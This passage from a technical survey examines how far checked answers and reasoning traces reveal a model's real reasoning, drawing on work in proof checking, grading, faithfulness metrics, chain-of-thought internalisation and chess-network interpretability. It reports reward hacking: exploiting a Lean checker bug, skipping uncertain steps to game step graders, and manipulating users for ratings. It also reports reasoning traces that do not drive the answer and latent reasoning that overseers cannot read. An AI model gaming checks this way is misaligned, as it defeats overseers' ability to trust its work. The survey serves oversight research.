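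Such bugs are rare, but they can matter more in a training loop, because a faulty proof that passes trains the model to write others like it. Ren and colleagues had reported the surprising result that their small model, in fast mode, solved 13 Putnam problems that the large one could not, often with certain functions for the sizes of sets. On the Lean users' forum, Rute (2025) pointed out that these functions could trigger a known Lean bug, which had already let through one bad miniF2F proof. Rute expected the miniF2F score to change by less than a percentage point. A loop that rewards every accepted proof would encourage the small model to exploit the bug, but the suspicion that it had learned to do so was unconfirmed because the Putnam proofs were not yet public.

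### Why unverified intuition does little harm here

Nothing certifies the network's intuition about which tactic or lemma to try. The network learns it partly from pretraining and partly from earlier proofs, and it is often wrong. Even with planning, the large DeepSeek model fails on 38% of the miniF2F test problems when it has only one attempt. Lean rejects those failed attempts, so if the model got much worse, users would receive fewer proofs, but each would be as sound as before.

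Three of the Olympiad problems AlphaProof solved required an answer as well as a proof. A general Gemini model generated 500 possible answers to each. These only had to include the right one, since the final solution needed a proof. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong answers for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

Lean checks the same proof that the user receives, so it matters much less whether the network learned what its overseer intended. A student trained only on answers, without proofs, lacks this protection unless the system also checks its answers at the time of use.

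Intuition still determines which theorems get proved and how much computation the proofs take, and a failed search doesn't show that a theorem is false. Intuition matters more when the model also chooses the problems or definitions. Hubert and colleagues note that research mathematics involves building new theory, which takes a sense of what is interesting, and Lean can't check whether a theory is interesting.

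Most tasks, such as choosing between two transit systems or summarising a novel, lack a checker of this kind because nobody can state exactly what would count as success. Most software has no formal specification, and a specification, like a theorem statement, can be wrong. If a specification requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Even within mathematics, Mathlib lacked so many concepts from Olympiad geometry that AlphaProof's developers found it impractical to state many of the questions. When a proof depends on facts about the world, such as the load on a bridge, Lean can verify the calculation but not the measurements.

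## How much does a correct answer show about the reasoning behind it?

Where no proof checker is available, most loops check only the final answer. The model in the earlier example reasons soundly on 40 of 100 five-option questions and guesses on the other 60. With one attempt per question, 23% of the kept traces are unsound. Loops usually allow more attempts. If the model gets ten per question and training keeps one correct trace for each question solved, the 40 sound traces remain, but each of the other 60 questions now has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of producing a correct guess. About 54 of them do, so 57% of the kept traces are unsound.

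The share of lucky traces rises because training keeps only one trace per question. If it kept every correct trace, ten attempts would yield 400 sound traces and about 120 lucky ones, and the share would stay at 23%. A cap on solutions per problem, like the one Singh and colleagues used, shifts training towards harder questions, where a correct answer is more likely to be luck.

### Lucky answers in real training data

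Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give a general formula. Let α be the chance that an attempt is truly correct, and ε the chance that an incorrect one passes anyway. The share of passing attempts that are incorrect is then

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

In the example, α is 0.4 and ε is 0.2, which gives 0.12/0.52, or 23%. An open-ended mathematics answer is much harder to guess. With ε = 0.01, the share is 1.5% when the model succeeds 40% of the time and 16% when it succeeds 5% of the time.

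To test this pattern, Rao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B attempt mathematics problems up to eight times each. Three mathematics PhDs then examined 300 solutions whose answers had matched the reference, without knowing how many attempts each problem had taken. Two language models judged a larger sample. The table gives the percentage of passing solutions that each judge rejected:

| Judge | Solved within 2 attempts | First solved in attempts 3–4 | First solved in attempts 5–8 |
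|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

The first column leaves out problems that the model solved on both of its first two attempts, so the share over all problems would be lower. The trend is still clear. The language models rejected at most about half as many solutions as the mathematicians did.

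More attempts can add data without improving the model. Rao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to prefer its correct solutions to its incorrect ones. Going from 2 attempts per problem to 16 tripled the number of training pairs, but the average score on five tests fell from 21.7 to 20.7. Lucky answers may be only part of the cause. Even with a perfect check, a solution the model finds once in 16 attempts is far from what it usually writes, so learning it takes a larger change to the model.

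Researchers differ on what counts as unsound reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes six recurring types of unsound reasoning in a small model trained on outcomes. One is the "miracle step", where the model reaches a crucial result without a derivation that a reader can follow. The grading instructions in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) count skipped steps as flaws, along with arithmetic errors and random guesses, so some of the traces graded as flawed are merely incomplete.

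Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, tracked how often correct answers came with flawed reasoning during reinforcement learning. In three models, 20% to 40% of correct outputs contained unreliable reasoning, as judged by Qwen3-32B. When they trained a 7-billion-weight model on final answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct outputs stayed near 30%. This is roughly what we would expect from the policy-gradient calculation, since sound and flawed traces with the same answer earn the same reward.

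How much a correct answer shows also depends on the type of question. The researchers took a larger model trained in the same way and examined by hand 20 outputs with correct answers on each of three tests. They found unreliable reasoning in 4 outputs from the 2024 AIME, 1 from the 2025 AIME and 10 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The samples are small, but the Qwen judge gave similar figures.

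Ding and colleagues then changed the reward to 1 for a correct output with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct output with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong output. GRPO compares each output's reward with its group's average. That average is below 0 while wrong outputs outnumber sound ones, so training still encourages flawed correct outputs. It discourages them once sound outputs outnumber wrong ones and the average rises above 0. The larger model's flawed share on the 2024 AIME fell from 15.5% to 7.1%, and its accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.4%. On GPQA-Diamond, the flawed share fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%.

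Outcome checks can also reject good work. *TinyV* (2025) reports that an answer-matching program wrongly failed about 20% of outputs during training, often because a correct answer was in an unexpected format. The program found no correct attempt for half of the questions, while a language-model judge found none for 35%. For code, the usual problem is weak tests that let incorrect programs pass. When *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) added problems with such tests, the trained model got worse, probably because it learned to ignore rare cases or to write programs that were too slow.

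### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A reasoning trace can be sound and still have no effect on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) defines two relevant measures. Causal importance tests whether cutting the trace short changes the model's answer. Sufficiency tests whether a reader can recover the answer from the trace alone.

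To measure causal importance, the researchers force the model to answer after the first *k* tokens of its trace and record the probability pₖ that it gives its eventual answer. For a trace of T tokens,

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS( Bernoulli(pₖ) ‖ Bernoulli(p_T) )

Bernoulli(p) is a yes-or-no distribution with probability *p* of yes. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two distributions are the same and increases as they become more different. Suppose a model working on 12 × 34 gives 408 a constant probability of 0.2 in the first half of its trace and 0.99 in the second. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.57 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the causal importance is about 0.29. If the model had given 408 a probability of 0.99 from the start, the causal importance would be 0.

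To measure sufficiency, the researchers delete the answer from trace *t*, which leaves t′. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows t′ to an answer ŷ, once with the question *q* in view and once without it:

SR(q, t) = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test, because the two answers can match even if the trace lacks some steps. A low score is therefore better evidence that a trace is vague than a high score is that a trace is complete.

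Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle, such as rotating a grid of numbers or finding a point in a triangle. They ran training separately for each kind, with 20,000 examples. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. They conclude that on tasks where it was near 0, the model's answer was effectively fixed before the trace began. In one case, training ended with traces that read "reasoning process here", placeholder text from the prompt.

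A low average doesn't by itself prove that the traces were unnecessary. It would also be low if a model worked out the answer in the first tenth of a trace and spent the rest rechecking it. But Yu and colleagues also repeated the training with a prompt that told the model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces finished about 5 percentage points less accurate, on average, than those that didn't. On tasks where either measure was high, writing a trace gave an advantage of 18 points. These results make it much more likely that the traces on the low-scoring tasks were unnecessary.

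Accuracy was a poor predictor of either measure. Only tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points showed reliable gains in both, and sufficiency fell on 63% of the others. On one kind of grid puzzle, accuracy improved while the traces shrank from worked steps to general plans. On a geometry task, the traces began to include line equations and intermediate points, and both measures rose. Traces that started out important and clear were more likely to stay that way.

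Results also varied by model and subject. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with low scores on most tasks, while a 7-billion-parameter one generally improved in sufficiency. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, outcome rewards raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. These models probably can't solve such problems in a single forward pass, so rewarding correct answers also encourages useful steps. The low scores come mostly from puzzles with shortcuts that a network can learn directly.

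Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on good traces before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks where both measures had ended near 0 and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write solutions as if teaching a student. The smaller model trained only on the written steps and not on the final answers. The table gives approximate results after the reinforcement learning that followed:

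| Expert traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without expert traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Even two examples had a noticeable effect. The model could apparently write useful steps, but outcome rewards alone did little to encourage this.

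The second remedy needs no expert. It adds one of the two measures to the reward for a correct answer:

reward = outcome + α · SR, or reward = outcome + β · CIR

Rewarding either measure generally raised the other, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model might raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, but the gains remained under a stricter version of the score that removes paraphrases of the question. A model can also raise causal importance without using the trace any better, by becoming less sure of the answer before it writes. The added rewards did not reliably help on tasks where the model initially got almost no answers right.

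Neither measure tests whether the steps are true, so an overseer would still need to check them. The trace that reached 408 through the false steps 12 × 4 = 46 and 12 × 30 = 362 could score well on both measures, because a reader who adds those two numbers will get 408, and the model may well have relied on them.

### What filtering does to a model's confidence

An overseer without time to check every trace might use the model's confidence to choose which ones to read. This requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) argues that training only on correct traces damages calibration, because the model never trains on examples of failure.

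They ask a model whether its answer is correct and calculate its confidence as

c = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They then sort N answers into groups Bₘ with similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

A model that reports 90% confidence on every answer and gets 60% right has a calibration error of 0.30. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

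Their method, also called EPICAR, follows STaR but keeps the failed attempts for a second task. The model learns to solve problems from its correct traces, and it learns to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether each attempt, right or wrong, was correct. The table shows results on MATH after three rounds:

| Model | Error at start | After STaR | After EPICAR | AUROC at start | After STaR | After EPICAR |
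|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.525 | 0.491 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.555 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.430 | 0.637 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.765 | 0.835 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.797 |

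Yeom and colleagues' results on STaR and calibration are mixed, although they write that STaR consistently harms it. Calibration error rose sharply for only one of the six models, Qwen-3-4B, and AUROC improved for four. The Llama models' accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points under STaR, so filtering may have altered them too little for a fair test. The evidence of harm is stronger on a programming test, where AUROC fell for both models, from 0.551 to 0.523 and from 0.622 to 0.577. These results show that filtering can make a model's confidence less informative, but it's unclear how often this happens.

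The case for training on failures is better. EPICAR gave a higher AUROC than STaR for every model in the table, and a lower calibration error for all but the two smallest. With votes weighted by confidence, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with EPICAR needed 10 attempts per question to match what the STaR version achieved with 30. However, the outcome check still labels a lucky guess "yes", so the model learns to be confident in the unsound trace behind it too.

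### From checking answers to checking steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of the two kinds of check in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-weight model on GSM8K and had people look for mistakes in traces that ended in the right answer. In one such trace, about how many face masks a man uses in two days, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and then gave the correct total.

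Some versions used a grader, a second model that scores solutions. An outcome grader learns to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, while a step grader learns from people's judgements of whether the steps so far are correct. Each system in the table wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose one by majority vote or with a grader's help:

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers (%) | Flawed traces among right answers (%) |
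|---|---|---|---|
| Own correct traces, as in STaR | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own correct traces, as in STaR | Outcome grader | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Step grader | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Own traces that the outcome grader scored highest | Outcome grader | 13.8 | 5.5 |

The first two systems give almost the same number of right answers, but the reasoning behind them is flawed far more often in the system trained on its own traces. The raters often disagreed, so the exact figures are uncertain. For the first system, the share with flawed reasoning is 7.9% if both raters must find a mistake and 31.7% if one is enough.

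The outcome grader was trained only on final results, yet its scores agreed more often with people's step labels (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising sound steps was easier for the grader than working out the answer itself. They warn that this agreement may not hold in other fields, because bad steps seldom lead to right answers in mathematics. For example, a system might earn high ratings from users by manipulating them.

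*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested step grading with much more data. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, most of which were convincing but reached wrong answers. The grader, built on GPT-4, estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution, so one doubtful step lowers the whole score. When the grader chose among many attempts at each problem, its choice was correct for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, the step grader reached 72.9%, an outcome grader 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

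The two large graders had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also compared smaller graders trained on identical solutions, which the large step grader labelled instead of humans. Step labels again worked better. Unlike outcome labels, they identify where a solution failed. Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final accuracy between the two kinds of label, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the small number of step labels in that study.

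Lightman and colleagues called the result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. But they measured success by final answers and did not train the model that wrote the solutions. Their experiment shows that a step grader is better at picking solutions with correct answers, but not what happens when a model is trained to score well with that grader.

### Graders of 2025 and 2026

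Modern step graders still make mistakes in both directions. Ding and colleagues tested several on traces with correct answers, some of which contained errors. A grader's recall is the share of flawed traces it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged traces that really are flawed:

| Grader | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3 | 91.0 |
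| Qwen3-32B | 85.1 | 90.8 |
| FAPO-GenRM-4B | 87.5 | 91.4 |

The first two often flagged trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction. The last is Ding and colleagues' own small grader, which was trained on Qwen3-32B's labels and slightly outperformed it. If 30 of 100 correct-answer traces were flawed and this grader performed as it did in the test, it would remove about 27 flawed traces and 4 sound ones. About 4% of the remaining traces would then be flawed, down from 30%. This estimate assumes that the model doesn't change its writing in response to the grader.

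In practice, training against step grades often changes how the model writes its reasoning. Ding and colleagues tried a reward equal to the share of steps before the first detected error. The model learned to skip the steps it was unsure of, and its progress stalled. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against a step grader can exploit the grader's errors in this way. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that such a grader predicts whether a step is right rather than checking it. Using one therefore brings back, at each step, the opportunities for gaming that automatic answer checks had removed.

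In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, called a verifier, to grade whole proofs written in ordinary language. It lists a proof's faults and gives a score of 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for minor gaps and 0 for a fatal error. They first rewarded it for matching human experts' scores. But a verifier can give a bad proof the right score while citing faults that don't exist, so they trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real. When they added this check to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate. The second model also produced those quality ratings, so the true improvement may be smaller.

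The verifier then supplied the reward for a prover, which writes a proof and assesses it. Apart from a check on format, the prover's reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-assessment) × (quality of self-assessment)

A worthless proof scores 0 if the prover rates it as perfect, but can score 0.24 if the prover labels it as wrong and explains why. A rigorous proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. Before this training, the prover tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find errors.

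As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to detect, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had other runs check any fault it reported. If these checks confirmed enough of the reports, the proof got the lowest score those reports supported. If no run found a real fault, the proof got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones, and the researchers report that the labels agreed well with expert opinion in spot checks.

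For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each 64 times, and revised the best ones until one passed all 64 checks or it had completed 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

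If each check had an independent 10% chance of catching a given error, the error would survive all 64 checks about once in 850 times. But the same model does every check, so an error it can't detect will pass all 64. Lean's kernel doesn't miss errors just because the prover does. The expert grading is encouraging, but it covered only a few dozen difficult problems, so it can't show how often a faulty proof would pass in everyday use.

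A step grader also checks only what the model wrote. On the puzzles where Yu and colleagues found causal importance near 0, every line of a trace could pass the grader without showing how the model reached its answer.

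## Can the written steps be removed, and does the network still carry them out?

Training a model on answers alone often lowers accuracy, possibly because the steps disappear all at once. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) describes stepwise internalisation, a method that removes them gradually. It first trains a model to write full traces, then deletes tokens from the front of the trace, a few at a time, and keeps training the model on what is left.

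Their own example is 12 × 34. The digits run backwards, units first, which makes them easier to predict, so 12 becomes 2 1 and 408 becomes 8 0 4:

| Stage | Question | Trace still to write | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
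| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | (nothing) | 8 0 4 |

At stage 0, the student writes 48 + 360 before the answer. At stage 1, it omits the 8 of 48 but can still write everything that follows. By stage 6, it goes straight from the question to 408.

Write the tokens of the trace as z₁, …, zₘ. After *s* deletions, training lowers

−log p(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, *y* | *x*)

With *s* = 0, this is the loss for distilling traces, and with *s* = *m*, it is the loss for distilling answers. The number of deletions grows steadily:

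s(t) = ⌊Δ · t/T⌋

Here *t* counts the training steps so far, T is the number of steps in one pass through the data, and Δ is the number of tokens deleted per pass, which was 8 for multiplication. The trace for two nine-digit numbers has 246 tokens, so the last token disappears during the 31st pass.

Each deletion changes the task abruptly, and accuracy sometimes fell to zero and never recovered. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, after each deletion. About 2% of the time, they also deleted extra tokens early so that the student got some practice at the next stage. Training still failed with 16 deletions per pass, and even with 8, it failed in one of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed. Deleting from the end of the trace worked much worse than deleting from the start. The last steps depend on the earlier ones,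 and Deng and colleagues suspect that the network then has too few positions left to work them out.

### What the method achieved

The table gives accuracy in per cent for GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 with 117 million weights:

| Digits in each number | Writing the steps | Trained on answers from the start | Stepwise internalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 95 |
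| 7 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| 9 | 100 | 0 | 99 |

The student can't have memorised these products, because it trained on only 808,000 of the about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible pairs of nine-digit numbers. It also answered 11 times as fast as the model that wrote out its steps.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, far fewer than the steps in the written calculation, so it can't carry out one step per layer and must do many at once. It does have more than one forward pass, because it runs once for each digit of the answer, which has up to 18 digits.

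With 11-digit numbers, the student could no longer learn to work without any written steps. With some steps deleted, it was still over 70% accurate and four times as fast as with the full trace, but its accuracy fell to zero when all the steps were deleted. Rearranging the calculation as a tree of smaller sums didn't help.

The results on GSM8K's word problems were less consistent:

| Model | Writing the steps | Trained on answers from the start | Stepwise internalisation |
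|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41 | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44 | 17 | 35 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 28 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 38 | 51 |

Mistral recovered 13 of the 30 points it lost without written steps, while Phi-3 recovered only 3 of 46, although it was the best of the four at solving the problems in writing. Skill at writing steps evidently doesn't predict how well a model can do without them. Word problems may also be harder to internalise than multiplication because their sequence of calculations varies, whereas multiplication always follows the same procedure.

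### Which slow procedures compress?

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, removed the steps all at once and used no reference answers. They ran a slow procedure several times on each question, kept the final answer if the runs agreed, and trained the model, Llama-2-70B-chat, to give that answer directly. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except in the fourth row, which gives agreement with human judges:

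| Slow procedure | Task | Direct answer | Slow procedure | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question, then answer | Join the last letters of several words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Rephrase the question, then answer | Follow a coin through a series of flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Rewrite the question without its bias, then answer | Trivia questions that contain a biased remark | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
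| Judge two replies on separate criteria, then merge | Choose the better reply | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| Write out the reasoning | GSM8K | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

The savings were large where the method worked. The distilled judge wrote 4 tokens per decision, compared with about 2,100 for the slow procedure.

Rephrasing accounts for only part of the jump to 98% on the letter task. When Yu, Xu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, it reached 69.5%, so more than half of the improvement came from practising the task on filtered answers. Filtering also helps explain how a student can beat the procedure it learned from, because an answer that wins a majority vote is more reliable than one from a single run.

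Written reasoning on GSM8K was the only procedure that did not compress at all. The others mostly help a model read the question properly or ignore a distraction. In a word problem, each calculation depends on an earlier result, which a single forward pass has to compute before it can continue. But this experiment is weak evidence that the steps can't be absorbed, because it used only 7,461 training examples and 43% of their answers were wrong. Deng and colleagues used about 50 times as many examples, and even training on the answers alone brought the much smaller Mistral model to 38%.

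Some work from 2025 uses latent reasoning, a middle course in which the model still takes extra steps before it answers but passes a list of internal numbers between them instead of writing words. Training can first replace the written steps with these internal ones, then teach the model to skip those it doesn't need. On GSM8K, this can nearly match the accuracy of written reasoning with far fewer tokens. The extra steps should ease the limit seen in GPT-2 Small with 11-digit numbers, but an overseer can't read them any more than the values inside a forward pass.

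### Inside the multiplication network

High accuracy on new problems shows that the student learned something general, but it doesn't show what the student computes. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) analysed the inner workings of the smallest network for which stepwise internalisation worked on four-digit numbers. Like most language models, it is a transformer. It has two layers, each with four attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another. It started from random weights, without pretraining, and saw only about one in a thousand of the possible pairs, yet it multiplied every test pair correctly. A network of the same design trained on the answers alone got fewer than 1% right, and a 12-layer version did no better.

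To see what such a network needs to compute, number the digits of each factor from the units upwards, a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. The products that belong in column *k* of the answer add up to

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all pairs with i + j = k

Adding the carry rₖ₋₁ from the previous column gives a running total:

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

The answer's digit is the remainder when ĉₖ is divided by 10, and the new carry is ⌊ĉₖ/10⌋. For 12 × 34, the columns are:

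| Column | Products | Running total | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The running total contains everything the network needs in order to write one digit and go on to the next. Bai and colleagues looked for it, and for the products behind it, in several ways:

- They replaced one digit of the question at random and measured how far the score of each answer digit moved. In the successful network, the right digits mattered. In the other, the middle digits of the answer hardly responded to some digits they depend on.
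- They trained probes, small models that try to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal values. The probes recovered the running total much more accurately from the successful network.
- They mapped where each attention head looks. In the first layer, a head typically combines one digit from each number and stores the result at the current position. When the network writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer go back to the positions that hold the pairs it needs.

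They also found that a head stores something close to a weighted average of the two digits' representations. This average identifies which two digits to multiply, but it is not their product. These representations lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. The unsuccessful network shows no such pattern.

Replacing input digits shows which ones affect the answer, and the probes show that the running total is present in the network, but neither test shows that the network uses it. Showing that would require changing the running total inside the network and checking whether the answer changes to match, which Bai and colleagues did not do.

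To test whether the running total is what direct training fails to find, they trained another two-layer network without any traces and added a penalty to its loss whenever two of its attention heads failed to predict the running total. This network reached 99%. Its attention patterns were similar to those of the first network, but one head attended to all the relevant digits at once.

If this account is right, the network doesn't carry out the steps in the traces it learned from. The traces multiply the whole first number by each digit of the second and add the rows, so the trace for 12 × 34 contains 48 and 360. The network multiplies single digits and adds up columns, so its running totals would be 8, 10 and 4. Both methods are correct, but an overseer who checked the traces would have checked only the method written there.

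### Why was direct training so hard?

The directly trained network soon learned the first two digits of the answer, counting from the units, and the last digit. It later learned the third, but never the four between the third and the last. Bai and colleagues attribute this failure to long-range dependencies, because each middle digit depends on many digits spread across the question and ordinary training settles on a solution that omits some of those connections.

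Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes this diagnosis, arguing that the dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line and giving them to a transformer, not from multiplication itself. Wei's alternative is a grid in which the cell in row *i* and column *j* starts with the product of bit *i* of one number and bit *j* of the other. At each step, values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, and the first column passes its carries to the next cell down, so each operation involves only neighbouring cells.

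A network with 321 weights learned this rule from numbers 2 to 6 bits long, then correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers, up to 4,096 bits long. Five other designs, including three transformers, predicted single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat the steps on grids larger than those in training.

Wei's result shows that the difficulty depends heavily on layout and on the kind of network. It is weaker evidence about multiplication without written steps, because Wei's network had a lot of help. The grid contained all the bit products from the start, training supplied the correct next state for each step, and the network took 4,106 successive steps on the longest numbers. This is closer to writing out the work than to answering directly. Wei tested only binary numbers and did not re-examine the mechanism that Bai and colleagues found. Their explanation still seems reasonable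 for a transformer that reads a line of digits and has to answer at once, though the claim that multiplication is hard because of long-range dependencies is too broad.

### Chess networks that play without search

Chess networks give a different kind of evidence because a network trained like AlphaZero learns from the search's visit counts, not from the lines of play behind them. If the network looks ahead, it learned to do so from the search's results, without being trained on the steps.

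Networks can learn a great deal from such results. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights on 15.3 billion judgements by Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time. For each legal move, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after it, and the transformer learned to predict that estimate. The transformer rates every legal move and plays the highest-rated one, without searching further ahead.

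The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33% of which started from positions in its training data. In a tournament among programs it was rated 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that labelled its data. By the Elo formula, a player that far behind should score about 8% of the points against the stronger one. The largest networks generalise well, but Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the search still cannot be distilled perfectly.

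The claim that the network plays at grandmaster level rests on its rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Its rating against other programs there was 2,299. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses the same label for a newer Leela network, which won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2,100. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the label, pointing out that online ratings run well above those from in-person games and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments.

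### Evidence of look-ahead

Strong play without search might come from look-ahead inside the network or from a large collection of rules about what good positions look like. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tests for look-ahead in a 15-layer Leela network trained on search results from an earlier Leela model. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, since these were the most likely to need look-ahead. Each puzzle has one best line: the player's move, the opponent's reply, the player's next move (the third in the line), and so on.

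The main test is activation patching. The researchers run Leela on a chess position and on a slightly altered copy, for example with one piece missing. They then repeat the first run, replacing the internal values for one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the choice of move changes a lot, the replaced values held information the network was using. Leela has a separate set of values for each square, which makes this test easy to interpret.

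In the tenth layer, the square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important square in each puzzle, other than those of the first move, the third move and the alteration, would on average reduce 50% only to about 37%.

They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting that one connection often did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections between squares together. A probe could read the third move's destination from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy with random weights.

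Together, these tests are much better evidence than a probe alone, because two of them change the network's internal values and measure the effect on its choice. But the positions were chosen because look-ahead seemed likely, so the tests don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

Cruz (2025) extended the tests to longer lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. A probe could read some information about the seventh move from the network, but only poorly, and the network's look-ahead seems to reach its limit near there. Cruz also found signs that the network considers more than one line. When there were two winning lines, damaging the values on squares in one often made the network choose the other.

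The mechanism varies with the type of position. The head that carries information back from the third move matters most when the opponent's reply captures the piece that just moved. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head stands out. The network therefore seems to have several specialised mechanisms rather than a copy of the tree search.

### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

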